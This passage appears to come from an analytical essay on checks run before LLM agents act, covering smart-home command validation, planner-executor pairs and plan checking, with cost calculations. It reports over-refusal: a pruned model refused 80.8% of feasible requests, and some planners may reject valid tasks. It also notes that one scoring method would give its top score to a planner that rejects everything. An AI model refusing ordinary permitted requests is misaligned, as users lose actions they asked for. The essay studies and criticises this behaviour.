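The first stage used 7.6 times as many tokens as it saved. Jin and colleagues reply that the tokens it used are less expensive than the ones it saved, because the first stage mostly reads, which a model can do quickly and in parallel, whereas code generation writes one token at a time. Prices reflect this difference. For example, a token of output from Claude Fable 5.2 costs five times as much as a token of input.

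But the code-generation calls must also have used mostly input tokens. They averaged about 3,000 tokens each, and Li and colleagues found that HomeBench's device information makes the prompt alone longer than that. If a command to one device takes perhaps 20 output tokens, avoiding 181 of these calls would save fewer than 4,000. The first stage outputs a verdict and a reason for every task. At 40 tokens per task, that would add 40,000. Jin and colleagues do not report how many input and output tokens the models used, but the first stage probably increased both.

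### When the check pays for itself

A prior check makes more sense when the alternative is a loop. Let c be the number of tokens each check uses, i the share of tasks it intercepts, and S the number of tokens saved by each interception. The check saves tokens overall only if iS > c, which means:

S > c / i = 3,263 / 0.181 ≈ 18,000 tokens

A single code-generation call uses about 3,000 tokens, far too few to justify the check. The table shows the same calculation for the loop in the earlier cost example, which starts with 3,000 tokens and adds 1,500 per turn.

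| What each interception avoids | Tokens avoided | Average net saving per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| One code-generation call | 3,000 | −2,700 |
| A loop of 2 turns | 7,500 | −1,900 |
| A loop of 4 turns | 21,000 | 500 |
| A loop of 10 turns | 97,500 | 14,400 |
| A loop of 20 turns | 345,000 | 59,200 |

The check therefore breaks even when the agent would otherwise spend about four turns on each instruction it intercepts. If prompt caching cuts the price of rereading to a tenth of normal, the break-even point rises to about eight turns, assuming the check itself is billed at full price.

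The share of invalid instructions matters just as much. About 39% of HomeBench's commands are entirely invalid, probably far more than in an ordinary home. If the check intercepted one-tenth as many tasks, each interception would have to save 180,000 tokens, or about 15 turns without caching.

An agent's first tool call can often provide the same benefit as a separate check. *SimuHome* requires the agent to call `get_room_devices` before it operates anything, and does not count a device command as successful if the agent skipped this step. Valid requests need that lookup anyway, and if a request is invalid, the agent needs only one more turn to report the problem. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 handled about nine in ten commands to missing devices this way. A separate check saves tokens mainly for agents that would keep searching after seeing the device list.

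### The price on valid commands

The two-stage method got 50.40% of valid single-device commands right, compared with 66.96% for the single-pass baseline. The difference is about one command in six, though Jin and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

The rule-based test is probably not the cause, because a correct command names a real room, device and function and so passes. The first stage may have rejected commands that the home could carry out, or the second call may have had no worked examples, which the published prompt marks as optional. In tests by Li and colleagues, the same model got only 30.40% of these commands right without examples. The experiment on 1,000 tasks could have distinguished between these explanations, but its published results cover only invalid commands.

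Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users give invalid instructions. If w is the share of single-device commands that are invalid, the two-stage method gets more of them right than the baseline when:

87.04w + 50.40(1 − w) > 14.07w + 66.96(1 − w), so w > 0.185

In a home where fewer than about 18% of commands are invalid, the baseline would make fewer errors overall. But this count treats all errors alike, and switching on the wrong heater is worse than refusing to switch on the right one. A household that cares more about the first mistake should accept the check even when a smaller share of its commands is invalid.

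Better models can avoid most of this trade-off. With worked examples and a single call, o3-mini got 83.77% of valid single-device commands right and rejected 88.36% of invalid ones. Li and colleagues also took the small Qwen model from the two-stage method and fine-tuned it on HomeBench's training set of about 139,000 commands. It then scored above 80% on both valid and invalid single-device commands in one call, and its scores held up on two device types missing from its training data.

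A model can also reach a high rejection rate on invalid requests by refusing most requests, valid or not. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes removing parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reduce the computation it needs, then retraining it on smart-home commands. One version, pruned by 50%, took no action on 99.9% of HomeBench's entirely invalid requests. It also refused 80.8% of the requests it could have carried out, compared with 7.7% for the full model. The researchers suggest that refusing is easier than writing a precise command, so a weakened model falls back on it. Jin and colleagues' plan to move the first stage to a smaller model that runs inside the home could lead to the same problem. They intend to use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one and might not have this effect, but a test on invalid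 commands alone would not show whether it did.

### Planning before acting

Cheng and colleagues tested a more general check before execution, using the tasks they had made impossible by removing necessary tools. One model, the planner, breaks the task into steps and identifies what each step requires. A second model, the executor, carries out the plan with the tools.

Planning can expose a missing tool early. Suppose an agent must find an order and pay for it but has no payment tool. An agent that works one step at a time can find the order before it notices the problem. A planner has to write down the payment step at the start, and no tool on its list matches that step. Cheng and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it separately.

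The table compares each model working alone with the same model as planner. Where a planner worked with several executors, the table gives the range. The token counts cover only the runs that correctly stopped.

| Planner | False continue rate alone | False continue rate as planner | Tokens to stop alone | Tokens to stop as planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% | 2,400 | 1,200–1,300 |
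| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% | 1,300 | 1,300–2,600 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% | 1,700 | 1,400–2,300 |

The best pair, with Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, continued on 2.6% of impossible tasks. The choice of planner affected this rate much more than the choice of executor, which changed it by less than five percentage points.

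Cheng and colleagues summarise the improvement as a fall in the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%, but each figure comes from a single system. The first is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone, and the second is for GPT-5.5 as planner with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as executor, so the comparison changes the planner as well as the design. Across all eight pairs, the rate averaged 11.9%, compared with 36.2% for the same planners working alone, so the design still has a benefit on this measure.

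It is also odd that the two models that were worst at stopping on their own became the best planners. They may be good at spotting gaps in a plan, or they may reject too many. The researchers tested the pairs only on impossible tasks and never measured false stops, so the experiment cannot show which is true.

Their combined score for possible and impossible tasks does not account for possible tasks that the planner wrongly rejects. For the possible tasks, it uses the success rate of the executor working alone, as if the planner had approved every one. A planner that rejected everything would therefore get the highest score this method allows.

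The best pair probably rejected some tasks that it could have completed. About 5% of the supposedly impossible tasks may have been possible, but the pair continued on fewer than 3%.

The token figures have the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pairs stop without using extra tokens. This holds with Qwen3.5-122B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as planners, but with GPT-5.5 as planner, two of the three pairs used about twice as many tokens to stop as GPT-5.5 did alone. More importantly, a planner also has to read every possible task, and nobody measured how many tokens that takes. In the two-stage smart-home method, this reading used the most tokens.

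### Checking the whole plan

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how checking a plan affects tasks that agents can complete. A planner proposes a sequence of tool calls, and a second model checks that the tools exist, that each step has the information it needs, and that earlier steps satisfy the conditions for later ones. The planner can revise a rejected plan, producing at most five versions in total. An executor then uses the approved plan as a guide while working in a ReAct loop.

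The results depended on the kind of task. The table shows GPT-5.4's results when following an unchecked plan and a checked one. ToolSandbox tasks use tools that change stored information, such as a contact list. The customer-service tasks simulate conversations with airline and shop customers.

| Tasks | Runs with no invalid call, unchecked | Runs with no invalid call, checked | Tasks completed, unchecked | Tasks completed, checked |
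|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BFCL | 47% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| ToolSandbox | 48% | 94% | 69% | 63% |
| Customer service | 93% | 93% | 51% | 46% |

On the first two sets, checking prevented many invalid calls but did not help agents complete more tasks, because they usually recovered from invalid calls anyway. On the customer-service tasks, it did not even reduce invalid calls. In a separate comparison on those tasks, checking up to five plans with GPT-5.4 added 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task, with no measurable improvement. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a customer's replies and changes in the stored records can make a plan out of date, though they did not test this.

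The program is not designed to reject instructions. If the checker rejects all five plans, the executor starts without an approved plan. Five rejections would be a good reason to ask the user or report a problem, particularly if each plan was rejected for lack of the same tool. But the checker can also reject plans that would have worked, so five rejections do not prove that a task is impossible.

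### Complete inventories and open searches

The tests on rooms and devices rely on the snapshot listing every device in the home. If it does, a single lookup replaces any number of searches. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, who gave their models the device list in the prompt, recommend a single call when controlling several devices, and an agent when recovering from failures.

An incomplete list causes false stops. If the list includes 95% of the devices in a home, the program will wrongly reject about 5% of valid requests, assuming that users mention all devices equally often. The same problem occurred on a larger scale in the retrieval experiment by Li and colleagues, where models often weren't shown the relevant room. With an old snapshot, the program will reject a request for a lamp that the owner plugged in an hour ago and approve one for a lamp that the owner has since unplugged. Jin and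 colleagues list dependence on a fresh snapshot as their method's main limitation.

Checking requests against a perfect device list would still miss some impossible ones. In *SimuHome*, some instructions are impossible because a heater is already at its maximum or a washing machine cannot finish by the time the user wants. The room, the device and the function all exist, so these requests would pass all three tests. A program could compare the deadline with the current time plus the minutes remaining, but it would need a separate rule for each kind of obstacle.

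Scheduled commands are even harder to check in advance, because the home can change before they run. If a user asks for the kitchen light to come on when the dishwasher finishes, the light may work now and be offline an hour later. *SimuHome*'s scheduling tool therefore confirms only that it has stored the commands, and the agent receives no error if one fails later. The program would have to check again at the scheduled time.

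Before a web search, a program can check that the agent has a search tool and that the question is clear, but it cannot list every page that might hold the answer. If the request is to find the cause of a software bug, the program can list all the files, but the agent has to read them to learn whether the cause is there. Cheng and colleagues limited their benchmark to fixed sets of tools for a similar reason. An agent that can look for new tools might find a replacement for the one they removed, making the task possible.

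A check that reads only the request and the tool list also cannot catch obstacles that appear once the agent uses its tools, so the agent has to recognise those during the run. Such obstacles occur in 37% of the task pairs in *AgentAbstain*.
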